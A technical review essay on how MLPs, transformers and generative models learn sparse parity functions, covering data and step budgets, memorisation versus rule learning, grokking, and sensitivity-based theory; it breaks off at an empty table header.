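The MLP reliably learned parities up to $d = 16$ with 8,000 training examples and up to $d = 22$, or 11 relevant bits, with 80,000. The number of candidate parities rises about 55-fold from $d = 16$ to $d = 22$, from 12,870 to 705,432. Since 10,000 steps were enough for $d = 22$ with the larger training set, the earlier limit of $d = 16$ must have come from a shortage of data, not steps.

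The transformer also learned parities up to $d = 16$ from 8,000 examples, but larger training sets made it worse. With fresh examples in every batch, it averaged 78.5 percent accuracy at $d = 10$ and stayed at chance for larger $d$. Paren found a case where a transformer with twice the width, 30 times the data and twice the steps did worse than the smaller setup.

Comparing training and test accuracy shows that the transformer fails in two ways. The next table is for $d = 18$. In the fixed-budget columns, every run has 10,000 steps. In the scaled-budget columns, the number of steps is 1.25 times the number of training examples, so the network trains on each example about 320 times, whatever the size of the training set.

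| training examples | fixed: passes | fixed: train | fixed: test | scaled: train | scaled: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 240,000 | not run | not run | not run | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| fresh | none | 50.0 | 50.0 | not run | not run |

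With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer fits almost all its training labels but is close to chance on new inputs, which is overfitting. With 80,000 examples, it can't fit even the training labels, which is undertraining. Both look like failure in a plot of test accuracy alone, but the overfitted network needs more data, while the undertrained one needs more steps or a way to learn more from each step.

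The two settings with 8,000 examples are identical, since 1.25 times 8,000 is 10,000 steps. Their test accuracies still differ by five points, which gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary between sets of runs.

Under the scaled budget, the longest parity that the transformer learned reliably rose from $d = 14$ with 2,400 examples to $d = 20$ with 240,000. Data and steps each increased a hundredfold, while the number of candidate supports increased about 54-fold, so the training required seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of supports. Because data and steps increased together, a run with 8,000 examples and 100,000 steps would be needed to show how much of the improvement at $d = 18$ came from the extra steps alone.

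Paren argues that larger training sets slow the transformer's learning even when the number of passes stays the same. At $d = 22$, training accuracy reached 90.4 percent with 24,000 examples but only 77.1 percent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. I don't think training accuracy is enough to show this, because memorising 24,000 labels is easier than memorising 240,000. Test accuracy rose from 59.7 to 70.2 percent with the larger set, so the network with more data was closer to learning the parity.

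### How many different inputs are there?

At these lengths, a training set can contain a large share of all possible inputs. There are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits, fewer than the 80,000 examples in one of Paren's training sets. A random sample of that size contains about 70 percent of all the strings, so most test inputs also appear in the training data. A model that memorized the training set and guessed on all other inputs would reach about 85 percent accuracy. The transformer reached 73.6 percent in that setting under the fixed budget, so its score is not evidence that it found the rule.

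The runs with 8,000 examples at $d = 16$ are much better evidence. The examples cover about 11 percent of the strings, and the transformer still got every test input right. The MLP's success at $d = 22$ is even stronger evidence, because 80,000 examples are only about 2 percent of the 4.2 million possible strings.

The small number of strings also complicates the comparison with fresh data. There are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits, so each string appears about 625 times in the 2.56 million draws that make up 10,000 batches of fresh examples. The transformer trained on those batches ended at chance. With a fixed set of 80,000 examples, which almost certainly includes all 4,096 strings, the same transformer averaged 97.5 percent. Both conditions therefore used the same labeled strings, and each string appeared equally often on average.

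So neither the repetition of inputs nor their variety can explain the difference at this length. The fixed set and the fresh stream differ in how evenly the strings occur. In the fixed set, each string occurs 20 times, give or take four or five, and the more common strings stay more common throughout training. In the fresh stream, these imbalances change from batch to batch and average out.

Comparing the MLP with the transformer is harder still. At the default width, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate, and only the transformer used dropout, weight decay and gradient clipping. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would fail somewhere in the same range of lengths, and doesn't present the results as a contest. Parameter count probably doesn't explain why the transformer did worse, because an MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned parities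 up to $d = 18$ from fresh data, while a transformer with about 40,000 struggled at $d = 8$. The experiments don't show which of the other differences matters.

Paren also tried training first on a tenth of an 80,000-example set and then on the full set. The best of the three schedules tested spent 90 percent of its steps on the subset.

### Why a small sample can speed up training

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, had already studied this effect by changing one thing at a time. Their main task was a 6-bit parity on 20 bits, and their main network had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. The network learned the parity in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step on the full set also takes 64 times as much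 computation, so they estimate that training on the smaller set takes about 100 times less computation in total.

Paren suggests that more varied data make the transformer's gradients noisier and so hide the relevant bits. This noise can't account for the speed-up that Liu and colleagues measured, because they used full-batch training, which has no random variation between batches. It may still add to the effect in ordinary training.

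Their explanation concerns the balance between layers. They analyse a single unit with a quadratic activation on a 2-bit parity:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\, a\, (w \cdot x)^2 .$$

Under the correlation loss, a gradient step changes the two sets of weights by

$$\Delta a = \frac{\eta}{2}\, w^\top \hat M w, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\, a\, \hat M w, \qquad \hat M = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i x_i^\top ,$$

after which they rescale $w$ to length 1. The direction of $w$ determines which bits the unit uses, but it changes at a speed proportional to the output weight $a$, which starts close to zero. Before the unit can find the relevant bits, $a$ has to grow.

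If the first two bits are the relevant ones, $w^\top \hat M w$ equals $2w_1w_2$ on the full population, which is about $1/d in size for random starting weights. On a sample of $N$ examples, chance correlations make it about $1/\sqrt N$. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.01, so $a$ grows roughly three times as fast. The chance correlations contain no useful information about the parity, but they enlarge $a$, which then speeds up the search for the right bits.

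Liu and colleagues prove that training briefly on $N$ examples and then on the full population takes on the order of $(Nd)^{1/4}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. By their analysis, training on the full population from the start takes about $\sqrt m$ steps, where $1/\sqrt m$ is the typical size of the initial output weight. The theorem requires $N$ to be between $d$ and $d^2$, which limits $N$ to 400 for 20 bits. It therefore doesn't cover the 6-bit experiment with 16,384 examples, and the evidence for the explanation comes mostly from the interventions.

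In the most telling experiment, coin flips replaced the labels in the first phase. The network then trained on the full data with correct labels and learned the parity about as quickly as it did after a first phase with real labels. Random labels contain no information about the support, but training on them still makes the output layer grow.

Liu and colleagues also changed the balance between layers directly. Starting with smaller weights in the first layer and larger ones in the later layers removed the advantage of the small sample. Using a higher learning rate for the first layer than for the later ones mostly removed it too. The network trained on all inputs is therefore slow mainly because the standard starting weights are poorly suited to it. Training on a small sample corrects the balance automatically and works across a wider range of starting scales.

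They ruled out unbalanced bits as the explanation for the speed-up. In a small random sample, each bit takes one of the values $+1$ and $-1$ slightly more often than the other, and this imbalance makes parities easier to learn. But the speed-up remained when they chose samples in which every bit averaged exactly zero. Fresh data with the same imbalances as a small sample gave a much smaller speed-up, unless the imbalances came from an unrealistically small sample of about 32 examples.

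The effect also appeared for full parities, on 20 bits with an MLP and on 10 bits with a transformer. A full parity has only one candidate support, so the speed-up can't come from narrowing down candidates. The speed-up grew with network depth and task difficulty, and shrank with network width.

These results fit the difference between Paren's two networks surprisingly well. Paren used Adam for the MLP and AdamW, a close variant, for the transformer. Liu and colleagues found that AdamW removes the advantage of small samples for MLPs but not for transformers. The advantage presumably disappears in MLPs because AdamW adjusts each weight's step size separately. In a transformer, the bottleneck seems to be the weights that determine which tokens it attends to. For the 6-bit parity with fresh batches, starting these weights at eight times their usual scale greatly sped up training. Normalising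 the quantities they produce almost closed the gap between small and large training sets.

So an apparent limit on the degree a network can learn may be partly due to a poor choice of scale. If Paren had rescaled the attention weights, the transformer might have learned parities longer than 10 bits from fresh data. Rescaling would change the constant factor in the amount of training needed, perhaps by a lot, but Liu and colleagues don't show that it changes how fast that amount grows with the degree.

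### Noise and the preference for simple rules

A different explanation for why transformers have trouble with parity is that they are biased toward simple rules. Researchers often measure simplicity by average sensitivity, and a parity has the highest possible sensitivity for the number of bits it uses. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this bias by training on inputs with errors. They computed each label from the correct bits and then flipped each input bit with probability $p$, to see whether a network could still learn the rule that holds for correct inputs.

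For a 4-bit parity on 20 bits, 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time) were trained on 5,000 examples at each noise level. Without noise, both types succeeded about equally often. With noise, almost no LSTMs learned the parity, while some transformers still did. Runs tended to either learn the parity or fail completely.

By Zhao's formula for noisy inputs, if each bit flips with probability $p < \frac12$, the flips change the parity less than half the time, so the parity of the noisy bits is still the best possible prediction. But the noise weakens its correlation with the label by a factor of $(1-2p)^k$, so the degree $k$ matters more than it does without noise. If one bit in ten flips, measuring the correlation takes 6 times as many examples for a 4-bit parity, 87 times as many for a 10-bit parity and about 7,500 times as many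 for a 20-bit parity. Peters and colleagues kept the degree at 4, so they didn't test how the effect of noise changes with degree.

For most other rules, the best predictor from noisy inputs is simpler than the true rule. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random rules that depend on a few of 10 bits. The transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data, but they often learned the simpler rule, so they made mistakes on noise-free inputs.

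To isolate the preference for simplicity, the researchers used a task whose true rule output 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits were set. With a fifth of the bits flipped, a simpler, much less sensitive rule predicted the labels almost as well. Transformers learned the simpler rule, whereas LSTMs memorised their training data. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded sensitive rules, transformers could learn the true rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range.

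The trap works because a simpler rule fits the data nearly as well. A parity on uniformly random bits has no such rule, since no other parity correlates with it. A preference between rules that fit equally well therefore can't explain why a transformer with plenty of data stays at chance accuracy.

Paren attributes the transformer's trouble with long parities to a strong preference for simplicity. In tests with some wrong labels, the transformer coped better with the errors than the MLP did but had more trouble with long parities. We would expect both results from a network that is slow to fit anything complicated, including wrong labels. But calling this a preference for simplicity mostly redescribes the slow training. Liu and colleagues' experiments give a more specific cause for at least part of it, because changing only the scale of the attention weights made transformers learn the same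 6-bit parity much sooner.

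## Rule learning against memorisation on finite data

Training for more steps may not overcome the limits of a fixed training set. A network can memorise its examples before it finds the rule behind them, as Paren's transformer did when it fitted 2,400 labels but stayed near chance on new inputs. Memorisation and rule learning are easier to measure separately in generative models, which produce new examples instead of labelling given ones, because an experimenter can check every output against both the rule and the training set.

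### Parity as an image-generation task

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained generative models on black-and-white images of 6 by 6 pixels, or 36 bits. They split the bits into groups of size $G$ and used only images in which the signs in every group multiply to $+1$, so each group obeys a full parity of degree $G$. With $G = 3$, there are 12 groups with four valid patterns each, so $4^{12}$, or 16.8 million, of the 69 billion possible images are valid.

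Most of the models were diffusion transformers. During training, a diffusion model receives an image with random noise added and learns to predict the clean image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise gradually.

This task contains the parity problem of the earlier sections. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $\tilde x_j$ for the noisy value of bit $j$ and $t_j = \tanh(\tilde x_j/\sigma^2)$ for the best guess at that bit from its own noisy value. The best prediction for bit $i$ that also uses the rule is

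$$\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \tilde x] = \frac{t_i + \prod_{j \neq i} t_j}{1 + \prod_j t_j},$$

where the products run over the bits in the same group. To use the rule, the network has to multiply the other $G - 1$ bits. If every $t_j$ is 0.5 in size, their product is 0.25 for $G = 3$ but only 0.004 for $G = 9$.

The formula averages over all valid images. On a fixed training set, a model achieves the lowest possible loss by averaging over the training images alone, and at low noise that average is the nearest training image. A diffusion model that fully minimised its training loss would therefore generate copies of its training images.

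Wang and colleagues generated 2,048 images at intervals during training. The *rule-learning time* $\tau_{\text{rule}}$ is the step at which more than 90 percent of the images reliably satisfy the rule in every group. The *memorisation time* $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the step at which more than 10 percent are reliably exact copies of training images. Wang and colleagues call the period between these times the *innovation window*, because the model then generates images that are valid and mostly new.

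### How long the rule takes

The main network had 16.5 million weights and trained for a million steps with batches of 256. The next table gives its results with 4,096 training images.

| group size $G$ | number of groups | valid images | rule-learning time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 262,144 | about $10^3$ |
| 3 | 12 | 16.8 million | about $10^4$ |
| 4 | 9 | 134 million | about $10^5$ |
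| 6 | 6 | 1.1 billion | about $10^5$, in two of three runs |
| 9, 12, 18, 36 | 4 to 1 | 4.3 billion or more | not within $10^6$ |

Between $G = 2$ and $G = 4$, each extra bit multiplied the learning time by about ten. If this growth continued, $G = 6$ would take $10^7$ steps, ten times the length of the run. Two of three runs learned it in about a hundredth of the predicted time, so the tenfold growth doesn't hold in general, and we can't use it to predict how long $G = 9$ would take.

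The number of candidate sets doesn't predict the result for $G = 6$ either. A given bit's partners form one of $\binom{35}{G-1}$ possible sets, which is 6,545 for $G = 4$ and 324,632 for $G = 6$. The image layout may have helped. The transformer receives each pixel's row and column as part of its input, and if the groups fill the image row by row, each group of six is exactly one row, while some groups of four continue onto the next row. Training on shuffled pixels would test this.

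### How long memorisation takes

The memorisation time hardly depended on the rule. It depended on the number $N$ of training images:

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 35\, N^{1.14} .$$

For 4,096 images this gives about 460,000 steps, by which time the network has trained on each image nearly 29,000 times.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, had already found that, for small photographs of faces, the training time before memorisation grew roughly linearly with the size of the training set, while the time needed to generate good images didn't depend on it. They found the same linear growth when every step used the entire training set, and so used each image once per step whatever the size of the set. The number of updates per example, which Wang and colleagues suggest governs memorisation, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Bonnaire and colleagues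 attribute the delay to networks learning irregular functions slowly, since reproducing more images takes a more irregular function.

Larger networks learned the rule sooner, but they also memorised sooner, so size didn't necessarily widen the gap between the two. The largest network, with 129.5 million weights, still failed at $G = 9$ and above. The smallest, with 2.2 million, hardly memorised anything within a million steps.

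More data postpones memorisation without much effect on the rule-learning time. For $G = 6$ this made the difference between failure and success:

| training images | memorisation time from the formula | $G = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 | not learned |
| 2,048 | 210,000 | not learned |
| 4,096 | 460,000 | learned in two of three runs |
| 8,192 | 1.0 million | learned |
| 16,384 | 2.2 million | learned |
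| 65,536 | 10.8 million | learned in one of three runs |

The times above a million are extrapolations. Comparing the two times gives only a rough prediction, since with 2,048 images the rule should have been learned about 100,000 steps before memorisation. One reason may be that the training images influence the output well before 10 percent of it consists of copies. Wang and colleagues found that even the new valid images moved closer to the training set before the memorisation time.

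The paper attributes the failure at high $G$ to the same mechanism, in which the network memorises the training set before it can learn the rule. I think this holds for small training sets but not for large ones. With 65,536 images, memorisation was millions of steps away, yet two of three runs failed to learn $G = 6$. The smallest network failed at $G = 9$ with hardly any memorisation. Either a million steps weren't enough for those runs, or training had stalled for some other reason.

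### A rule or a list of patterns?

A network could pass the test for $G = 6$ by memorising the valid patterns instead of computing parity. Only 32 six-bit patterns are valid, and in 4,096 images each appears about 128 times in each group. A network that learned these patterns and combined them freely across groups would produce valid images that were almost always new.

Wang and colleagues found that up to $G = 12$, most valid groups in the generated images also occurred in the training set, which they describe as combinatorial creativity, meaning new arrangements of old parts. This result was almost inevitable, because 4,096 training images contain 12,288 groups of 12 bits, enough to cover about 99.8 percent of the 2,048 valid patterns. New valid groups could be common only for $G = 18$ and $G = 36$, where the networks produced them about as often as expected by chance.

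At $G = 9$, no network learned even the list of 256 valid patterns within a million steps, although each pattern appears about 16 times in each group.

For $G = 3$, Wang and colleagues also examined which clean image the network predicts from noisy inputs near a training image. After 14,000 steps, the network treated four images alike: the training image, a valid neighbour that differs from it in two bits, and the two invalid images between them. After 119,000 steps, most of the noisy inputs led to one of the two valid images, with no preference for the training image. By 492,000 steps, some inputs that had led to the neighbour led to the training image instead. The change to valid images happened at nearly the same time for all 2,000 starting noises they tracked, whereas memorisation spread gradually.

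### Predicting the bits in order

To check whether these results are specific to diffusion, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers, which generate an image one bit at a time and learn by predicting each bit from the earlier ones. The first $G - 1$ bits of each group are uniformly random and the last is their product, so predicting the last bit is an ordinary parity problem of degree $G - 1$.

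The GPT again learned the rule for $G$ up to 6 and then memorised the training data, but did both much sooner than the diffusion model of similar size. Memorisation took about $2.1\,N^{0.97}$ steps, or 6,700 for 4,096 images, nearly 70 times sooner than in the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random noise in diffusion training slows memorisation because the model never receives the same input twice, whereas a GPT receives the same opening bits repeatedly.

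With $G = 6$, the network took between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps to learn the rule, depending on the run. In one run, accuracy plateaued near 50 percent before rising further, as we would expect if the network had learned five of the six groups and was guessing on the last.

The loss at each position distinguishes rule learning from memorisation. When the network learned the rule, the loss fell on the last bit of each group. When it memorised, the loss on training images fell below that on new images at every position after about the eleventh. Ten of the first 11 bits are free, which allows 1,024 combinations, so on average only four training images share the same first 11 bits. From there on, a network that remembers its training images can often predict the next bit.

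In this model, the average loss per image is 36 bits for a network that guesses at random, 30 bits for one that has learned the $G = 6$ rule, and 12 bits for one that has memorised 4,096 images, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. For $G = 36$, learning the rule reduces the loss only from 36 to 35 bits.

### A count over all 36 bits

In the *exact-K* task, an image is valid if exactly $K$ of its 36 bits are $+1$. Although this rule involves every bit, the diffusion model learned it in around 1,000 steps, about as fast as parity with $G = 2$. The value of $K$ made little difference.

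Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by writing each rule as an energy, a function that is zero on valid images and positive on others. For signs, these energies can take the form

$$E_{\text{parity}} = \frac12 \sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{G} x_j - 1\Big)^2, \qquad E_{\text{count}} = \frac12 \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{36} x_i - (2K - 36)\Big)^2 .$$

The network has to learn the slope of the energy. For parity, the slope contains products of many bits, while for a count it depends only on the sum of the bits.

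One of their other tasks tests this explanation, although they don't use it that way. Each row of six bits in that task may contain 0, 2, 4 or 6 bits equal to $+1$. Those are exactly the rows with even parity, so the valid images are the same as for $G = 6$. Any energy for this rule must have degree 6, because a function that is zero on even rows and positive on odd ones always correlates with the six-bit parity. The models learned the counting rules in $10^3$ to $10^4$ steps, compared with about $10^5$ for $G = 6$, so the degree of the energy alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

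The difference probably comes from how often each valid image occurs. For the parity task, Wang and colleagues drew all valid rows with equal probability, which leaves every pair of bits uncorrelated. For the counting task, they first drew the count for each row. If the four counts are equally likely, half the rows are all $+1$ or all $-1$, and any two bits in a row have a correlation of 0.47. A network can use these correlations to learn which bits belong together, much as low-degree terms help a classifier when a function has a small leap.

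Pair correlations also explain the exact-K results. When the count is fixed, the sum of the bits has zero variance, and that variance depends only on the variances and pair correlations of the bits. The correlation between any two bits is $-\frac{1}{35}$ for every $K$, which fits the finding that $K$ made little difference. When the count is fixed in each row of six, the correlation between bits in the same row is $-\frac15$, and the models learned that rule even sooner. In parity with $G = 2$, the two bits of a group are always equal, so their correlation is 1. For $G \geq 3$, all pair correlations are zero.

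Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) prove a similar result in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. In their data model, a simple denoiser can learn pair correlations from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, but it needs at least on the order of the dimension cubed to learn higher-order statistics. For the higher-order statistics they study, the number of examples needed becomes linear in the dimension again when these statistics share a correlated hidden structure with the pairs.

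### Grokking on parity

The diffusion models and GPTs had to learn the rule before they memorised the data, but classifiers can learn it afterwards. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 ReLU units on fixed samples of a sparse parity, using batches of 32 and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a large sample, accuracy on training and test data rose together, and with a very small one the network never learned the rule. With samples of intermediate size, it grokked, generalising long after it had fitted every training example. More weight decay let the network generalise from smaller samples, but too much kept it from fitting the data at all.

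Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined the hidden units of a network that memorised its training data before it learned the rule. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 examples of a 3-bit parity on 40 bits, far more than needed to identify the three relevant bits. Training accuracy still reached 100 percent while accuracy on 100 test inputs was near chance. Test accuracy later jumped to 100 percent.

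To find the units that mattered, they removed units in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, until a prediction changed. The number of units needed to keep the predictions unchanged fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. By the end, six units were enough in three runs and eight in the other two. Those units had about the same average weight as the rest until shortly before the jump, when their weights began to grow rapidly while the others slowly shrank.

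Eight units can compute a 3-bit parity if each detects one setting of the three bits. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-unit version, and they suspect that the trained networks used something similar. A network built on the sum of the bits needs only four units, but no training run produced one. Runs with a 4-bit parity, and with a tenth of the weight decay, showed the same change from a dense to a sparse set of units. Merrill and colleagues think that the growth of a few units causes the jump in test accuracy, but their measurements show only that the two coincide.

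Weight decay plausibly explains why a network learns a general rule instead of memorising its training data. Once the network classifies every example by a wide enough margin, the hinge loss is zero and only weight decay changes the weights. It shrinks them until some margins become too small and the loss is no longer zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that training then favours whichever solution achieves the margins with smaller weights. A memorising solution needs larger weights for each extra example, whereas a general rule doesn't, so training favours the rule once the training set exceeds a critical size. They confirmed this account's prediction that a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it continues training on a much smaller dataset.

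Later experiments on sparse parity partly support this. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), weight decay determined how large the weights were when the network generalised. Varying the learning rate over a fourfold range changed the time the network took to generalise about fourfold, but changed the size of the weights by only 3 percent.

The delay before generalisation isn't inevitable. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned a 3-bit parity on 20 bits from about 300 examples without any delay when each step used the whole training set. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed how long small transformers took to learn division modulo a prime and, separately, to memorise random labels. Transformers that learned the rule faster than the random labels generalised at once. Consistent delays began at around the model size where memorisation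 became faster.

### Why classifiers can generalise after memorising

For a classifier, the correct rule and a memorised list of labels agree on every training example. A network can switch from the list to the rule without a lasting increase in training loss, and weight decay can favour the switch.

The two solutions conflict for a model that generates images without a prompt. A GPT that has memorised 4,096 images has a loss of 12 bits per image, and returning to the $G = 6$ rule would raise it to 30, so continued training leads away from the rule. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) argues that diffusion models in general have the same conflict, because a diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set generates only copies, whereas a supervised network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise.

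The difference comes from the task, not from diffusion itself. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to take images of two letters that stood for numbers and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. When each letter had one fixed image, each prompt had a single correct answer, as in classification. The model first memorised the training pairs and generalised to new ones much later.

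Weight decay therefore had a different effect in the parity generators. In the GPTs, Wang and colleagues found that a moderate amount delayed memorisation more than rule learning, which widened the window between them. In the diffusion models, weight decay had little effect on when either occurred until it was strong enough to prevent rule learning.

A classifier may generalise only late in training (grokking), and Paren's early stopping would cut off any run that was going to do so. The transformer's poor test accuracy with 2,400 examples therefore doesn't show that it couldn't have learned the parity from them.

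## What generalisation theory explains about parity

Generalisation theory studies how far a network's accuracy on new inputs can fall below its accuracy on the training examples. Its oldest results are based on counting the rules a learner can choose from, since more rules mean more examples are needed to rule out the wrong ones. For a learner restricted to parities, a little over $d$ random examples are enough, so these results give no reason for such a learner to fail.

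Neural networks can fit random labels. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 randomly labelled random strings of 40 bits until both fitted every example. A generalisation bound that holds for every function such a network can fit must therefore allow for chance accuracy on new inputs. Many functions fit the same examples, and accuracy on new inputs depends on which of them training tends to find.

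### Low-degree solutions

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) train a network on every input outside a chosen region. Any function that matches the target on those inputs fits the training data perfectly, whatever its values inside the region. The network's outputs inside the region therefore show which of these functions it has learned.

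Suppose $x_1 = +1$ in every training example and the target is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$. The function $x_2 + x_3x_4$ fits equally well and has a lower degree. Abbe and colleagues call it the *min-degree interpolator*. Every training set has exactly one, which is the fitting function with the smallest squared Fourier weight on the highest degree, then on the next highest, and so on.

With a majority vote of three bits, the consequences are easy to work out. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never both $-1$ in training, then $(1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)$ is always zero there, and adding any multiple of it to the target changes nothing. Adding $\frac12 x_3(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ cancels the term of degree 3:

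$$\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3) \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3) .$$

On the unseen input $(-1, -1, +1)$ the majority is $-1$, but the new function equals $+1$.

Abbe and colleagues prove that training finds the min-degree interpolator in three simplified models. One reweights fixed random features, and the other two are networks without nonlinear activations. Their evidence for transformers is experimental. The tendency to learn this interpolator is weaker with very large learning rates and in some other architectures, and it can fade when the target depends on many bits. A follow-up, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), found that the tendency was clear when the input symbols are evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane, a case that covers inputs of $+1$ and $-1$. It was weaker with other kinds of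 input. What else determines which solution a transformer learns is still an open question.

For parities, such a tendency is disastrous whenever the training inputs leave out the wrong region. If a relevant bit is always $+1$ in training, the min-degree solution drops it, and on inputs where that bit is $-1$ the answer is always wrong. Or suppose every training string contains at most one $-1$. The full parity then agrees with a linear function,

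$$x_1 + \dots + x_d - (d - 1),$$

which is 1 when all bits are $+1$ and $-1$ when exactly one is not. With two bits at $-1$ it equals $-3$, while the parity is $+1$.

When examples are drawn at random from all inputs, the effect of a preference for low-degree polynomials depends on the number of examples. Polynomials of degree 10 or less on 22 bits have 1,744,436 coefficients, so one of them almost certainly fits any labels on 80,000 random examples. A learner that always chose the lowest degree would therefore not find an 11-bit parity from 80,000 examples. Paren's MLP did, so that network's preference for low degree can't be strict. Such a preference also can't explain failure on unlimited fresh examples, because no simpler rule fits them.

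### Low-sensitivity solutions

Bhattamishra and colleagues measure simplicity by average sensitivity divided by the number of input bits, $d$. This ratio is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. It is about 0.5 for a function chosen at random and $k/d$ for a parity of degree $k$.

The first experiments measured the sensitivity of untrained networks, mostly on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between $-10$ and $10$, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, and LSTMs were noticeably more sensitive. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though transformers' was still lower.

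Bhattamishra and colleagues use Bayes' rule to connect how often random weights produce a function to how often training finds it. A learner that drew random weights until some fitted the data would end up with each fitting function in proportion to how often random weights produce it. They cite evidence that the functions SGD finds resemble those such a learner would find. The resemblance is limited for sparse parities, where Barak and colleagues found that training times don't look like those of a random search.

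The coin-flip experiment tests the preference during training. The labels follow no rule, so the networks differ only in how they fill in the inputs they haven't trained on. Across 20 datasets, with 100 runs for each architecture, sensitivity rose gradually in both transformers and LSTMs. The transformers fitted all the labels with a much less sensitive function than the LSTMs.

This preference helps with sparse parities. A 4-bit parity on 40 bits has a normalised sensitivity of 0.1, far below that of a random function. On rules that depend on only a few bits, the transformers generalised almost perfectly even when 10 percent of the training labels were wrong, while the LSTMs overfitted. But Peters and colleagues later found that the two architectures learned a 4-bit parity on 20 bits about equally often from clean data.

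The advantage of low sensitivity shrinks as the parity's degree rises. A parity of 20 bits out of 40 has a normalised sensitivity of 0.5, the same as a typical random function, and the full parity has a value of 1. A bias towards low sensitivity then favours almost any other function that fits a small training set.

### Why transformers need fine tuning to compute parity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the preference to the transformer architecture. An attention layer computes weighted averages over the input positions, using the *softmax* function to make the weights positive and sum to 1. If the average is spread over $d$ positions, flipping one bit changes it by only about $1/d$. Flipping any bit in a parity reverses its value, so a later part of the network must amplify these small differences.

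*Layer normalisation* can enlarge small differences between the activations at a position. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which is tiny when the activations are nearly equal. Chiang and Cholak used this in 2022 to construct a transformer that computes parity at any input length.

Write $B(x)$ for the combined amplification over all layers on input $x$, $\mathrm{as}(f)$ for the average sensitivity of the network's output, $H$ for the number of attention heads per layer, and $C$ for a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that

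$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}_x[B(x)^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{\sqrt{d \log d}} - \frac{H}{d} .$$

For the full parity, $\mathrm{as}(f) = d$, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt d$. Increasing $d$ from 100 to 10,000 raises it about sevenfold, and either the weights or the amplification must grow to match. For a majority vote, the average sensitivity is only about $0.8\sqrt d$, so no extra amplification is needed on average, though it is needed on the rare strings where the vote is nearly tied, because flipping almost any bit on the larger side can change the result.

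Strong amplification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this by the *sharpness* of a solution, the average squared change in the output when a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ shifts the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho} \big(f_{\theta + \Delta}(x) - f_\theta(x)\big)^2 .$$

The main theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs, followed by the limit of very small parameter shifts. For a network with outputs of $\pm 1$, the sharpness is at least the limit of $\mathrm{as}(f)/d$, the average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that is exponentially small in the network's width. For full parity this limit is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. For majority the limit is zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

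Randomly shifting the biases just before a layer normalisation adds a random vector to the activations, so their standard deviation is rarely tiny and the normalisation amplifies them much less. This lowers the average sensitivity to far below $d$. Two functions whose average sensitivities differ this much have very different amounts of Fourier weight on high degrees, so they must disagree on a substantial share of inputs.

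A shift of any fixed size makes the network fail once the input is long enough. At any given length, a shift can still be small enough to do no harm, but the theorem gives no figure for inputs of 20 or 30 bits.

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers with a width of 128 on four functions, using strings of 4 to 30 bits and ten runs for each length. Training lasted 10,000 steps with batches of 1,024 random inputs. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured how much the output changed.

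| function | average sensitivity | theoretical minimum for long inputs | measured rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
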